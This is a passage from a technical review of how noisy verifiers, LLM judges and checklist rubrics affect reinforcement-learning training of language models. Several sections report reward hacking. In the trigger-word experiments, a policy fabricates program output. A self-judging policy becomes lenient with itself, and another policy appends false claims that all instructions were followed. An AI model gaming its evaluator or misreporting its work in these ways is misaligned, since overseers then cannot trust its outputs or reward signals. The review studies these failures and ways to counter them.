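The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-3B with 10,239 Python problems, drawing verdict errors separately for each response. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of validation problems at the first attempt. After two passes through the data, it solved an average over five runs of 20.8% with correct verdicts, 18.6% at $J=0.7$, 13.4% at $J=0$ and 0.16% at $J=-0.1$. Training with a checker only slightly worse than chance thus left the model able to solve almost none of the problems. The result at $J=0.7$ fits the prediction of slower learning, but that model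 was still 2.2 percentage points behind the one trained on correct verdicts when training stopped, so the experiment doesn't show that it would have caught up.

The prediction that it would catch up also assumes that training has no penalty for drifting from the starting policy. Rad and colleagues find that with such a penalty, the policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a lower $J$ moves that point closer to the starting policy. This may partly explain some much larger losses. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, describes experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues with a drift penalty and no clipping, in which random flips caused losses of between 0.2 and 30.7 points. A short rerun with clipping recovered about six points.

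$J$ is useful for judges because it combines both error rates. According to Gupta and Joshi, one language model checking mathematics answers accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, which gives $J=0.50$. Random flips at a rate of 25% have the same $J$, but they may not have the same effect on training. Even at 10% noise, where all four of Plesner and colleagues' patterns had $J=0.8$, the patterns led to different scores.

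### Errors in a graded score

An overall score from 1 to 10 is usually off by a point or two rather than flipped, and the effect of that error depends on its size relative to the real differences between responses. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) calculate how often such an error gives a response an advantage with the wrong sign.

Suppose the judge's score for response $j$ is its true quality plus an error $\xi_j$, and the errors are independent, normally distributed and have standard deviation $\sigma_\xi$. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score, which contains the mean error $\bar\xi$. The error left in the comparison is $\xi_j-\bar\xi$, with variance

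$$\mathrm{Var}(\xi_j-\bar\xi)=\sigma_\xi^2\left(1-\frac1G\right)$$

in a group of $G$ responses. It is slightly smaller than $\sigma_\xi^2$ because each response's own error also enters the mean. Now take a response whose true quality is one standard deviation, $\sigma_R$, above the group's mean. Its advantage is positive as long as the remaining error does not fall below $-\sigma_R$, so

$$P(\text{correct sign})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_\xi\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right),$$

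where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In a large group, this is $\Phi(1)$, about 84%, when the error is as large as the true spread. When the error is twice as large, it is $\Phi(0.5)$, about 69%. In a group of eight, the figures are 86% and 70%.

If a judge's errors are independent from call to call, averaging four scores halves $\sigma_\xi$ and raises 69% to 84%. Averaging does not help with errors that recur on every call, and the same paper found such errors in Gemini-3-Flash. The researchers reworded and reordered travel plans without changing their content, then had the model score them at temperature 0. It gave identical scores to identical text, but for medium-quality plans that had to suit five people, the scores of the reworded versions had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. If the policy's responses to one prompt differ in real quality by about the same amount,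 the 84% figure applies.

A judge that gets the sign right 69% of the time is poor at picking the best of several responses, but it may still be good enough for training. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compares the two uses on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a model of about one billion parameters. With 10% of verdicts flipped at random, choosing among finished answers lost 43% of its gain, while two training runs reached 91% and 106% of the result with exact verdicts. Training averages over many verdicts, while selection depends on whichever answer scores highest. However, the two runs differ too much to reveal a loss of a few points, so this result is compatible with the losses that Plesner and colleagues found when they flipped verdicts on single responses.

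### What the policy can already do

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with random rewards, and its score on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 rose from 40.8% to 57.5%, even though a random reward has $J=0$ and a policy should learn nothing from it. Correct rewards raised the score to 71.0%, so the gain from random rewards was more than half as large.

The effect depended on the task. On the logic puzzles in SynLogic, correct rewards raised the model's score from 1.5% to 42.6%, while random rewards raised it only to 10.2%. On the broader reasoning benchmark BBH, random rewards lowered the score from 45.2% to 32.7%. Llama-3.1-8B, which is weaker at mathematics, fell from 32.5% to 26.8% on MATH-500 with random rewards and rose to 38.6% with correct ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that a policy tolerates bad rewards mainly on tasks it can already do.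 They measure this existing ability with pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct.

Another explanation is that Qwen2.5 had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word 21% of the time. But Wu and colleagues found that random rewards also raised scores on puzzles about newly defined operations, whose text neither Qwen nor Llama could complete. Llama's score rose from 60.4% to 69.2% and Qwen's from 27.2% to 53.6%. Prior exposure is therefore unlikely to explain all the gains, though Gupta and Joshi regard the cause as unsettled. One remaining possibility is that clipping favours whatever the policy already tends to write.

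In either case, the reward contained no information about which answers were right, so the gain must have come from abilities the model already had. An experiment on a familiar task can therefore make a training method look more tolerant of noise than it is. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions and still raised Qwen2.5-7B from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although $J$ was still 0.4. The same effect may have contributed to Plesner and colleagues' main result, since Qwen3 8B already scored 0.487 on MBPP and many of its early answers were cut off for length.

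A chat model can already write a brief or polite reply on some attempts, and it can probably meet many other instruction-following criteria some of the time too. Training mostly has to make such replies more frequent. Corrupted verdicts are likely to do more harm when the model almost never follows the instruction.

### False positives and false negatives

Equal flip rates are convenient for experiments, but a real judge may be too lenient or too strict. Rad and colleagues compared a lenient checker with a strict one at the same $J$ of 0.3. The policy ended at 14.6% with a checker that accepted every good response and 70% of bad ones, and at 16.0% with one that rejected every bad response and 70% of good ones. They conclude that false positives are more harmful and say that their theory supports this. However, their formula for late training suggests that false negatives are more harmful,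 because the remaining error shrinks as $1/t^2$ without them and only as $1/t$ with them.

Their expression for the advantage gap, $J/\sigma$, suggests that the better checker depends on how good the policy is. On a problem that the policy solves 12.8% of the time, its average before training, the strict checker accepts about 4% of responses and the lenient one about 74%. The standard deviations of the rewards are then 0.19 and 0.44. Dividing $J = 0.3$ by these gives a gap between good and bad responses of 1.56 for the strict checker and 0.68 for the lenient one. These values are for very large groups. With the experiment's groups of eight, in which the strict checker often rejects every response, the gaps are about 0.75 and 0.60. The lenient checker gives the larger gap once the policy succeeds more than half the time. If the errors are random, a strict judge is therefore better for a policy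 that usually fails a criterion, and a lenient judge for one that usually meets it.

Plesner and colleagues tried 25 combinations of the two rates, but they note that their method cannot separate the effects of the two. For each group of 16 programs, they randomly decided whether to fail every passing test, with probability $a$, and independently whether to pass every failing test, with probability $b$. If only one of these happens, all 16 programs get the same reward and the advantages are zero. If both happen, which has probability $ab$, every test result flips and the advantages are reversed. If neither happens, which has probability $(1-a)(1-b)$, the advantages are intact. Swapping $a$ and $b$ changes neither probability.

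False positives are dangerous because a policy can learn to cause them, and tests with random errors also miss this. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) made a checker's errors depend on the response. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers, with four responses per problem. Random errors mostly delayed learning. False negatives that followed a rule also mostly delayed it, because the policy learned to avoid whatever the checker rejected. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and kept improving.

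False positives that followed a rule did lasting damage. In one experiment, the checker accepted any response that contained the word "Certainly". The policy added the word and still did most of the arithmetic correctly, but it stopped improving early. Gupta and Joshi report a final score of 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for clean training. In another experiment, the word was "python". The policy wrote code that it couldn't run and made up the output, and its score fell to 0.6%.

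Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with what they call conditional advantage, the average advantage that responses with the trigger would have under correct verdicts. If the trigger is common at the start and tends to appear in bad responses, rewarding it causes a collapse. If it tends to appear in good responses, progress stalls once every response earns the full reward. A rare trigger that tends to appear in bad responses usually disappears before it does harm.

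The error rate at the start of training is therefore a poor predictor of the outcome. In another experiment, the checker accepted answers slightly above or below the correct number, and the policy reached a plateau. When the researchers halved the range to cover only one side, the checker made fewer mistakes at first, but the policy ended up worse, especially with OLMo3-7B. This was probably because the policy learned to overestimate or underestimate.

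### Mistakes nobody injected

Weak unit tests are a natural source of false positives. They accept the same wrong program every time, so these errors do not average out as random flips do. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 MBPP problems with either the original tests (about three per problem) or a newer set (about 105 per problem), doing five runs of 400 steps with each set.

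The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but on held-out problems the two policies differed by only 0.20 points, with an upper bound of 0.75. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that the original tests had rewarded and the stricter tests had rejected. Of these, 48% were wrong, and the rest had failed the stricter tests for reasons other than a bug.

Persistent false positives did little harm here, apparently because the policy had no general way to produce them. The wrong programs were specific to their problems, the untrained model already wrote them, and their share did not grow during training. By contrast, the word "python" worked on every problem. The models were small and the runs were short, so a stronger policy might still find something to exploit.

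Language models that check answers can be far more lenient than unit tests. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that public code tests caught 82–91% of wrong programs, while a language model that checked answers to olympiad problems caught only 9–13% of the wrong ones. Even if the model accepted every correct answer, its $J$ was therefore at most 0.13. A developer might still trust it because its rejections were nearly always right.

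Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with a language model judge, which read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 for clean training, and ended at 0.869. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, it peaked at 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652, while the scores given by the judge kept rising. This pattern is consistent with reward hacking, although the researchers did not identify a trick that the policy had learned. By comparison, training with 40% of groups flipped at random reached an average peak of 0.817.

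Both judges recognised more than 90% of the correct programs, but the programs the smaller one accepted were less often correct. That fits the idea that false positives caused the harm but doesn't prove it, because each judge had only one training run and scored only its own policy's programs, and a policy that writes more bad programs gives its judge more chances to accept one. Whether a program is correct also has a definite answer, unlike whether an apology is warm.

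## Checklists in place of one overall score

A judge that gives an apology one overall score has to infer what a good apology needs. A checklist, which is a rubric of yes-or-no items, supplies those requirements in advance. Policies trained on checklists have mostly done better than those trained on overall scores. That alone doesn't show that the reward became less ambiguous, because a checklist also has the judge check things it might have missed, and it gives partial credit.

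### From an instruction to a training pair

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on ordinary chat requests in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They call the method Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF).

It starts by extracting a checklist from each instruction. The researchers preferred a "candidate-based" method to asking a language model to list the requirements directly, because such a list may only repeat the instruction in pieces. Four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, answer the instruction with varying success, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then lists the ways an answer could fail. It writes each item as a yes-or-no question and gives it an importance weight from 0 to 100. For a request to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish, the questions are whether the text is in Spanish and whether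 the translation is accurate and complete.

In early runs, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response, which suggested reward hacking. The researchers then added one item with the maximum weight to every checklist. To satisfy it, a response must address the request directly, without off-topic material, and suit the context in tone. This item is much vaguer than the others and combines two requirements.

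The judge, again Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scores each item from 0 to 100 instead of answering yes or no. It does so 25 times, and the trainer averages the scores. For an item such as "does the response contain the letter R at least three times?", the model also writes a small program, but only if it is highly confident that a program can check the item exactly. A pass counts as 100 and a fail as 0. If $\bar j_k$ is the judge's average score for item $k$ and $v_k$ is the program's result, the item's score is

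$$q_k=\tfrac12(\bar j_k+v_k),$$

or just $\bar j_k$ if there is no program. A response that the judge rates at 70 on the letter count thus gets 85 if the program passes it and 35 if it doesn't. The response's total is the average of the $q_k$, weighted by importance.

The policy generates two responses to each of 130,000 instructions. The researchers keep only the 40% of pairs whose scores differ most on at least one checklist item, label the response with the higher total score as preferred, and train with DPO. This selection discards many pairs that the judge scored almost the same, so it probably removes some noise as well.

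### Results against reward models and overall scores

The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same instructions with several other signals. Two came from Skywork and ArmoRM, reward models trained to predict which response people prefer, and two came from judges that used no checklist. One judge rated each response on four general qualities, such as helpfulness and honesty, and the other gave an overall score. The overall-score judge was the same model as in RLCF, with a nearly identical prompt, and it scored each response 25 times.

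| Training signal | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.4 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge, four general qualities | 74.6 | 80.0 | 70.1 | 52.8 | 33.7 |
| Judge, one overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
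| Checklists (RLCF) | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

IFEval uses programs to check constraints such as word counts. InFoBench splits each instruction into yes-or-no questions, and the FollowBench figure is the share of responses that meet every constraint. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval report win rates on general requests. (The IFEval and FollowBench columns average the published results over four measures and five difficulty levels. Two averages printed in the paper don't match those results: 76.0 for Skywork on IFEval and 72.6 for the four-quality judge on FollowBench.)

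RLCF was the only method that improved every score. Skywork did slightly better than RLCF on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval, but it made the policy worse on IFEval and FollowBench. The overall-score judge lowered the policy's scores on all five benchmarks, though by only 0.3 points on Arena-Hard. It used the same judge model as RLCF, so RLCF's advantage over it came from the checklist and the other changes that came with it.

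The size of the benefit is less certain. The largest gain, six points, came on InFoBench, which grades responses with yes-or-no questions much like those in training. On IFEval, where programs do the grading, the gain was only 1.3 points, and Viswanathan and colleagues note that their trained models' scores varied moderately on that benchmark. The benefit also depended on the starting model. With the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has had no instruction training, RLCF scored 51.7 on FollowBench, while plain imitation of chat transcripts scored 55.8. The published version of the paper reports improvements for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B Instruct.

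One of their examples, a Spanish translation, suggests how the overall score went wrong. The judge gave an overall score of 100 both to "¡Hola, ¿cómo estás?" and to a garbled string of Spanish, English and Chinese fragments. With the checklist, the same judge gave the first 95.2 and the second 0. Averaging 25 overall scores could not have corrected the error, because the judge made the same mistake each time.

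The policy trained with checklist scores followed detailed instructions better than the policy trained with Skywork. Better agreement with human preferences doesn't explain this result. On the difficult chat questions in RewardBench, a test of whether a scorer picks the preferred response, checklist scores were right 80.7% of the time and Skywork 89.9%.

### Partial credit inside the GRPO loop

RLCF scores a fixed set of responses before training, so the policy can't adapt to how the judge scores. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) instead scores responses against checklists during GRPO training. Its method, Soft-RLVR, sets the reward to the fraction of items that the judge accepts, which is the usual rubric formula with equal weights. If a prompt asks for three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel", a response that meets two of these requirements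 earns 0.67, whereas it would earn 0 under a pass-or-fail verdict on the whole response.

They trained Command R7B on 56,339 prompts with constraints that a program can check, but used an LLM judge for the reward instead. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the checklists in advance, and either GPT-OSS-20B or GPT-OSS-120B was the judge. For comparison, the same judges gave one yes-or-no verdict on each whole response. The table shows scores on IFEval, where the untrained policy scored 73.89 and a policy trained with the program's checks as the reward scored 88.92.

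| Reward | GPT-OSS-20B as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole response | 80.80 | 85.58 |
| Fraction of checklist items met | 84.20 | 85.00 |

The checklist added 3.4 points with the weaker judge. The single verdict did half a point better with the stronger judge, but that difference means little because each figure comes from the best of several learning rates.

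The researchers also compared the judges' verdicts with the program's. GPT-OSS-20B accepted 48% of responses that met every constraint and rejected 66% of those that didn't, which gives a Youden's index $J$ of 0.14. On single constraints, it accepted 87% of those that were met and rejected 72% of those that weren't, so $J$ was 0.59. Part of this gap is expected because errors on single constraints accumulate. If its errors were independent, a judge that recognises 87% of met constraints would accept 76% of good responses with two constraints and about 67% of those with three. But 48% is lower than either figure, so whole responses were probably also harder for the judge to assess.

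The larger judge had a $J$ of only 0.26 on whole responses, yet training on its single verdicts produced the best policy in the table. Dash and colleagues suggest that some of its apparent errors were reasonable. If a prompt asks for two science fiction books, the program counts two list items and accepts *1984* and *Brave New World*, while the judge may reject them as political fiction. Their genre is open to interpretation, and the program doesn't check it.

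### A policy that judges itself

Dash and colleagues then had the policy act as its own judge, using the same parameters for both tasks. Its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps, while the reward it gave itself rose. They call this "always-yes collapse". An update can raise the reward by improving the responses or by making the judge more lenient, and the training objective does not favour the first over the second. Once the judge accepts every item, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from.

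Yuan and colleagues' model improved over three rounds of judging itself, but their procedure alternated between scoring and training. Dash and colleagues updated the writer and the judge together, so a lenient judge could affect the next batch immediately.

To prevent the collapse, Soft-SVeRL trains the model on labelled examples of correct verdicts and on confident verdicts about its own recent responses. It also penalises yes votes on responses that had failed at least one item. With eight votes per item, it reached 77.02 after 100 steps. Training with GPT-OSS-20B as a separate judge and the DeepSeek-R1 checklists reached 82.41 after 200 steps. With a separate judge, the policy can't raise its reward by becoming a more lenient judge of its own responses, though it can still learn to exploit the wording of a rubric.

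### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues report that their best rubric method beat overall scoring by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond. In the baseline, "Direct-Likert", GPT-4o-mini rates each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric or a reference answer. Both percentages are relative to the baseline's score, so a rise of 6.2 percentage points, from 20% to 26.2%, would count as a 31% gain.

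In the best method, the judge gave one overall rating, using the rubric as guidance. Training on a weighted sum of separate verdicts also improved on the untrained model but did less well overall. Using the same four generic rubric items, such as "the response is concise", for every prompt did worse than using rubrics written for each prompt.

Gunjal and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that separates some of the causes. They trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. The judge gave one overall rating in every row below, and the rows differ only in what the judge was shown.

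| What the judge saw besides the prompt and response | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written with the reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Giving the judge only a reference answer produced 7.8 of the 12 points that the best rubric gained over no rubric, so much of the improvement came from giving the judge a description of what a good answer contains. In a related test, GPT-4o-mini, the judge model, wrote the rubrics itself without reference answers, and the policy scored 32.7%. The judge's ratings were much more useful when it had a list of what to look for, even when that list came from a separate call to the same model rather than from a stronger model or an expert.

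HealthBench grades responses with rubrics, so it may favour policies trained with rubrics, just as InFoBench may favour RLCF. GPQA-Diamond uses multiple-choice questions, which avoid this problem, and the gain there was much smaller.

### When several verdicts are better than one

Separate verdicts can also help through simple statistics. Suppose a judge has to pick the better of two apologies and applies five criteria, each of which points to the better apology 80% of the time. The judge goes with the majority. If the errors are independent, the majority is right whenever at least three criteria are:

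$$\binom53 0.8^3\,0.2^2+\binom54 0.8^4\,0.2+0.8^5\approx0.942.$$

If all five criteria always agree, because they measure the same thing in different words, the majority is right only 80% of the time.

| The five verdicts | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| Independent | 94% |
| Identical half the time, otherwise independent | 87% |
| Always identical | 80% |
| Independent, but one criterion is right only 20% of the time | 85% |

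The last row has a misaligned criterion, meaning one that usually favours the worse response. For example, it might reward detail when the customer wanted a short apology. Removing this criterion would help.

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) derive a general version in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*. They code a preference for one response as +1 and for the other as −1. The probability that the weighted sum of the verdicts picks the wrong response is then at most

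$$\exp\!\left(-\frac12\,\frac{(w^\top\mu)^2}{w^\top\Sigma\,w}\right).$$

Here $w$ is the vector of weights, and $\mu$ measures how strongly each criterion favours the better response. A useless criterion has a $\mu$ of 0, and a misaligned one has a negative $\mu$. $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the errors, which describes their size and how far they coincide. The bound falls when the criteria carry more signal and rises when their errors are large or shared.

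For $m$ criteria with equal weights, equal strength $\mu$, equal error variance $\sigma^2$ and the same correlation $\rho$ between any two errors, it becomes

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}\right).$$

The last fraction is the number of independent criteria that the $m$ criteria are equivalent to. With $\rho=0$, it equals $m$, so each added criterion helps. With $\rho=0.5$, five criteria are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and adding more can never raise this to 2. The formula gives only a loose upper limit on the error rate. In the example, $\mu$ is 0.6 and $\sigma^2$ is 0.64, so the limit for five independent verdicts is about 25%, while the true rate is 6%.

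The calculation assumes that all the criteria help answer the same question of which response is better, but checklist items often measure separate things. If the judge is wrong about warmth, a correct verdict on length doesn't fix the mistake. The other items only make the mistake a smaller part of the total, and when the responses are otherwise equal, GRPO cancels even that benefit by dividing by the standard deviation.

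How a rubric combines the verdicts also matters. If a response must pass every item, errors accumulate instead of cancelling. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ten checks that each wrongly fail 5% of good responses, which together pass only about 60% of them ($0.95^{10}$). In one of the paper's experiments, a rubric passed 5.6% of correct security reports when every check had to succeed and 69.4% when one failure was allowed, using the same judge verdicts.

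### Redundant and misaligned criteria in practice

Shen and colleagues found that carelessly written criteria can be worse than none. On 350 difficult response pairs from JudgeBench, GPT-4o picked the better response 55.6% of the time without criteria and 42.9% of the time with criteria that a model had written from the prompt alone. Accuracy rose to 66.8% when the model also saw eight sample responses before writing the criteria. On a larger set of human preferences, however, even criteria written this way slightly reduced accuracy, from 67.1% to 64.7%.

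Their method is based on the terms of the bound. If more than two of the eight sample responses meet a criterion, a model splits it into narrower ones. The procedure then drops criteria that overlap with others or that favour answers from a weak model, Llama3-8B, over answers from GPT-4o. Finally, it reduces the weight of criteria whose verdicts tend to agree. The average rubric grew from about 7 items to 20, and accuracy reached 73.3% on JudgeBench and 73.7% on the human preferences. With equal weights, accuracy was 70.0% and 71.2%, so most of the improvement came from the choice of criteria.

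The researchers also trained two policies on 4,000 chat prompts, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. The table gives overall scores on BiGGen Bench, a benchmark of open-ended tasks.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 77.9 | 67.0 |
| Judge without a rubric | 78.5 | 66.3 |
| Ordinary generated rubric | 79.2 | 66.9 |
| Refined rubric | 82.8 | 71.1 |

The ordinary rubrics beat the judge without a rubric by less than a point, while the refined ones added about four points more. Splitting an assessment into items therefore does not guarantee a better reward.

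### Did the reward become less ambiguous?

A denser reward could explain some of these gains, since partial credit leaves fewer groups in which every response gets the same reward. Dash and colleagues changed both the questions and the density of the reward, so their comparison cannot separate the two effects. But in Gunjal and colleagues' comparison, the judge used the same ten-point scale with and without the rubric, and the rubric still helped. The overall-score judge in the RLCF experiment also scored on a fixed scale, from 0 to 100. Girrbach and colleagues found that such scores tend to bunch near the top, so density may have contributed there, but only because the judge's scores covered too little of the scale.

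There is stronger evidence that a checklist's content matters. Dash and colleagues kept GPT-OSS-20B as the judge and changed only the source of the checklists. After 200 steps, the policy scored 75.07 with checklists written by the untrained policy, 82.41 with DeepSeek-R1's, and 85.90 with the true list of constraints. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar result for exam questions. Agreement among six judge models (1 is perfect agreement) was 0.47 on questions without a rubric and above 0.95 on those with one, but the official answer inside the rubric accounted for nearly all of the benefit.

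Asgari and colleagues tested the format of the checks separately from their content. Their judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, graded reports on security flaws in simulated cloud systems. The researchers had planted the flaws, so they knew which reports were correct. They gave the judge the same six handwritten checks as a checklist, as one paragraph for an overall verdict, or as items to score from 1 to 5. In all three formats, the judge passed 96–98% of correct reports and rejected every flawed one. With twelve model-written checks, it passed only 4–8% of correct reports, again in all three formats, mostly because the checks included requirements that were not in the task.

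The format did matter on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers that people have marked as faithful or unfaithful to a source text. The judge passed 41% of the faithful answers when it was given ten generic checks as a list, and 75% when it was given the same checks as a paragraph. Asgari and colleagues attribute this difference to the rule that an answer fails if it fails any one item.

In experiments on agreement with people, splitting the overall score into separate ones also helped little by itself. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared overall and separate scores for student essays. On one essay prompt, GPT-4o's overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.44 with people's, and its scores on five separate qualities had correlations of 0.36 to 0.50. After the researchers added examples and context,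 the correlations for the separate scores rose to between 0.47 and 0.55. Llama 3.1 70B agreed with people slightly more on the overall score (0.58) than on any of the separate ones. The comparison between overall and separate scores is rough because the two sets of human scores came from different guidelines.

The RLCF experiment offers a partial test on instruction following. Checklists extracted directly from the instruction should give the judge little information beyond the instruction itself. Training with them produced about the same gain on InFoBench as training with candidate-based checklists (84.3 against 84.1), so restating the requirements as separate questions may be enough for some purposes. But on FollowBench, the model trained with them scored only 72.8, compared with 75.3 for candidate-based checklists and 71.4 for the untrained model.

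None of these experiments measured ambiguity. To do so, researchers would need to use criteria that can reasonably be read in more than one way and count how often the judge changed its reading with and without a checklist. The constraints that Dash and colleagues used, such as a required number of bullet points, left little to interpret.

A checklist can make the judge's interpretation of a request more consistent without making it correct. Shen and colleagues show a rubric for the request "Write an email for selling my website speed optimization services", which also asks for the email to be as short as possible. The first version of the rubric set a limit of 100 words. That number isn't in the request, so it was the rubric-writing model's interpretation. A fixed limit stops the judge from switching between interpretations, but if the user wanted 40 words, the judge now applies the wrong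 limit every time.

The refined version of the same rubric has 30 items, none of which sets a word limit. It includes items for an analogy, case studies, statistics and an account of the technical process, and one item for concise language. A policy that satisfied them all would write a long e-mail. Each item is narrower than "is this a good e-mail?", but together they misrepresent what the user asked for.

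Narrow items can also remain hard to judge. Viswanathan and colleagues found that averaging five scores per item instead of 25 cut scoring time from 92 hours to 40 and kept most of the benefit. But the gains on FollowBench became less consistent, with clear losses on constraints about content and situation. For those constraints at least, the scores probably still contained random noise after the instructions were split into checklist items.

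Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this difficulty directly in *RubricEval*, a benchmark of single criteria that people had written or checked for instruction-following tasks. They kept criteria on which four judge models had disagreed when assessing the whole checklist at once, and had the same models reassess them one at a time. The criteria on which the four models then agreed became the easy set. The others entered the hard set if two further models agreed on the right verdict, and were otherwise discarded. GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 84% on the easy set and 56% on the hard set, where guessing would give 50%. The most ambiguous criteria were probably among those discarded, so even the 56% may overstate how well GPT-4o judges contested items.

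## A verifier trained on human verdicts

The judges described so far mostly relied on a prompt to tell them how to assess a criterion. A developer can instead train the judge on people's verdicts. He, Li and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained such a judge, which they call a rubric verifier, and used it to reward a policy. Their paper, *AdvancedIF*, appeared at the computational linguistics conference ACL in 2026. It introduces a benchmark of the same name and a training method, Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning (RIFL).

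### Who wrote the prompts and rubrics

AdvancedIF has 1,645 conversations. In 402 of them, a single message contains six or more instructions, such as on tone, length and format. Another 736 average about eight turns, and the last response must follow instructions from earlier turns. In the remaining 507, the instructions are in the system prompt, where a developer sets a chatbot's behaviour before the user writes anything.

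Annotators from the data-labelling company Surge AI wrote all the prompts and rubrics. They kept only prompts on which a model's last response had failed, and they avoided prompts with ambiguous intentions. The person who wrote a prompt also wrote its rubric of up to 20 criteria, and so knew what the prompt meant. Other people then reviewed the rubric.

The reference judge is OpenAI's o3-mini, and a response counts as correct only if it meets every criterion. The best model in the paper, GPT-5, scored 77.9%. The top score on Mercor's AdvancedIF leaderboard is 86.7%.

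### Training the generator and the verifier

People could not write a rubric for every training prompt, so He and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on several thousand human rubrics to write more. They compared its criteria with human criteria for other prompts. Precision is the share of generated criteria that the human rubric also contained, and recall is the share of human criteria that the model also generated. Their harmonic mean, the F1 score, rose from 0.639 to 0.790. If precision and recall were equal, about a fifth of the generated criteria had no human counterpart, and the model missed about a fifth of the human ones.

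The verifier is another fine-tuned Llama 4 Maverick. For its training data, annotators marked each criterion yes or no and gave a reason. In one example, a response recommending hikes in the Ozarks is checked against seven criteria. One requires trail names in bold, italic and underlined headers. The annotator marked that criterion no because the headers were only bold, and marked the other six yes.

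The verifier first learned to imitate such reasons and verdicts on about 5,000 prompts. In a second stage, on about 14,000 prompts, it wrote its own reasons and verdicts, and its reward was the share of its verdicts that matched the annotator's. This reward was verifiable because a program can compare two yes-or-no answers.

On held-out responses, the verifier's F1 score against human verdicts rose from 0.515 before training to 0.656 after the first stage and 0.728 after the second. The human labels therefore brought Meta's model to about the level of o3-mini, an existing reasoning model that scored 0.723 on the same test.

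The verifier's prompt lists all the criteria together, which may reduce its accuracy. Pan and colleagues, who took about two thirds of their benchmark items from AdvancedIF, compared this format with a separate call for each criterion. When GPT-4.1 gave reasons, its balanced accuracy was 70% with all the criteria together and 82% with one at a time.

### What the policy gained

He et al. then trained a policy, again starting from Llama 4 Maverick. Surge's annotators wrote the training prompts, and the generator wrote the rubrics. A response earned a reward of 1 if the verifier judged that it met every criterion in the rubric, and 0 otherwise.

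The policy's average score on AdvancedIF rose from 51.4% to 58.1%. On MultiChallenge, another benchmark of multi-turn conversations, it rose from 37.4% to 40.3%. MultiChallenge has only 273 prompts, so the gain is about eight more successes. On IFEval, where programs check the responses, the score barely changed (89.9% to 90.0%), but it had little room to rise.

The AdvancedIF gain is probably too large to be explained by chance in the choice of prompts. But the judge was o3-mini, which often disagrees with people and used the same prompt as the training judge. A policy that learned to exploit a weakness shared by both judges would also score higher. The absolute scores depend on the judge too. Pan and colleagues found that on another instruction-following benchmark, GPT-5.1 judged that a set of responses met 55% of the criteria, while GPT-4o judged that the same responses met 80%.

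### Responses that praise themselves

In early runs, the policy added statements such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, and the verifier sometimes accepted these claims. He et al. added two criteria to every rubric. One requires the response to be free of odd artifacts such as long self-evaluations, and the other requires its last sentence to be complete. Because the reward is all-or-nothing, a response that fails either criterion gets no reward.

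They report that this solved the problem in their experiments. Their evidence is an example in which the user asks for five number jokes for a kindergarten class. Without the added criteria, the policy followed each joke with a note on the requirements it met, then revised and repeated the whole set. With the criteria, it wrote five jokes and stopped.

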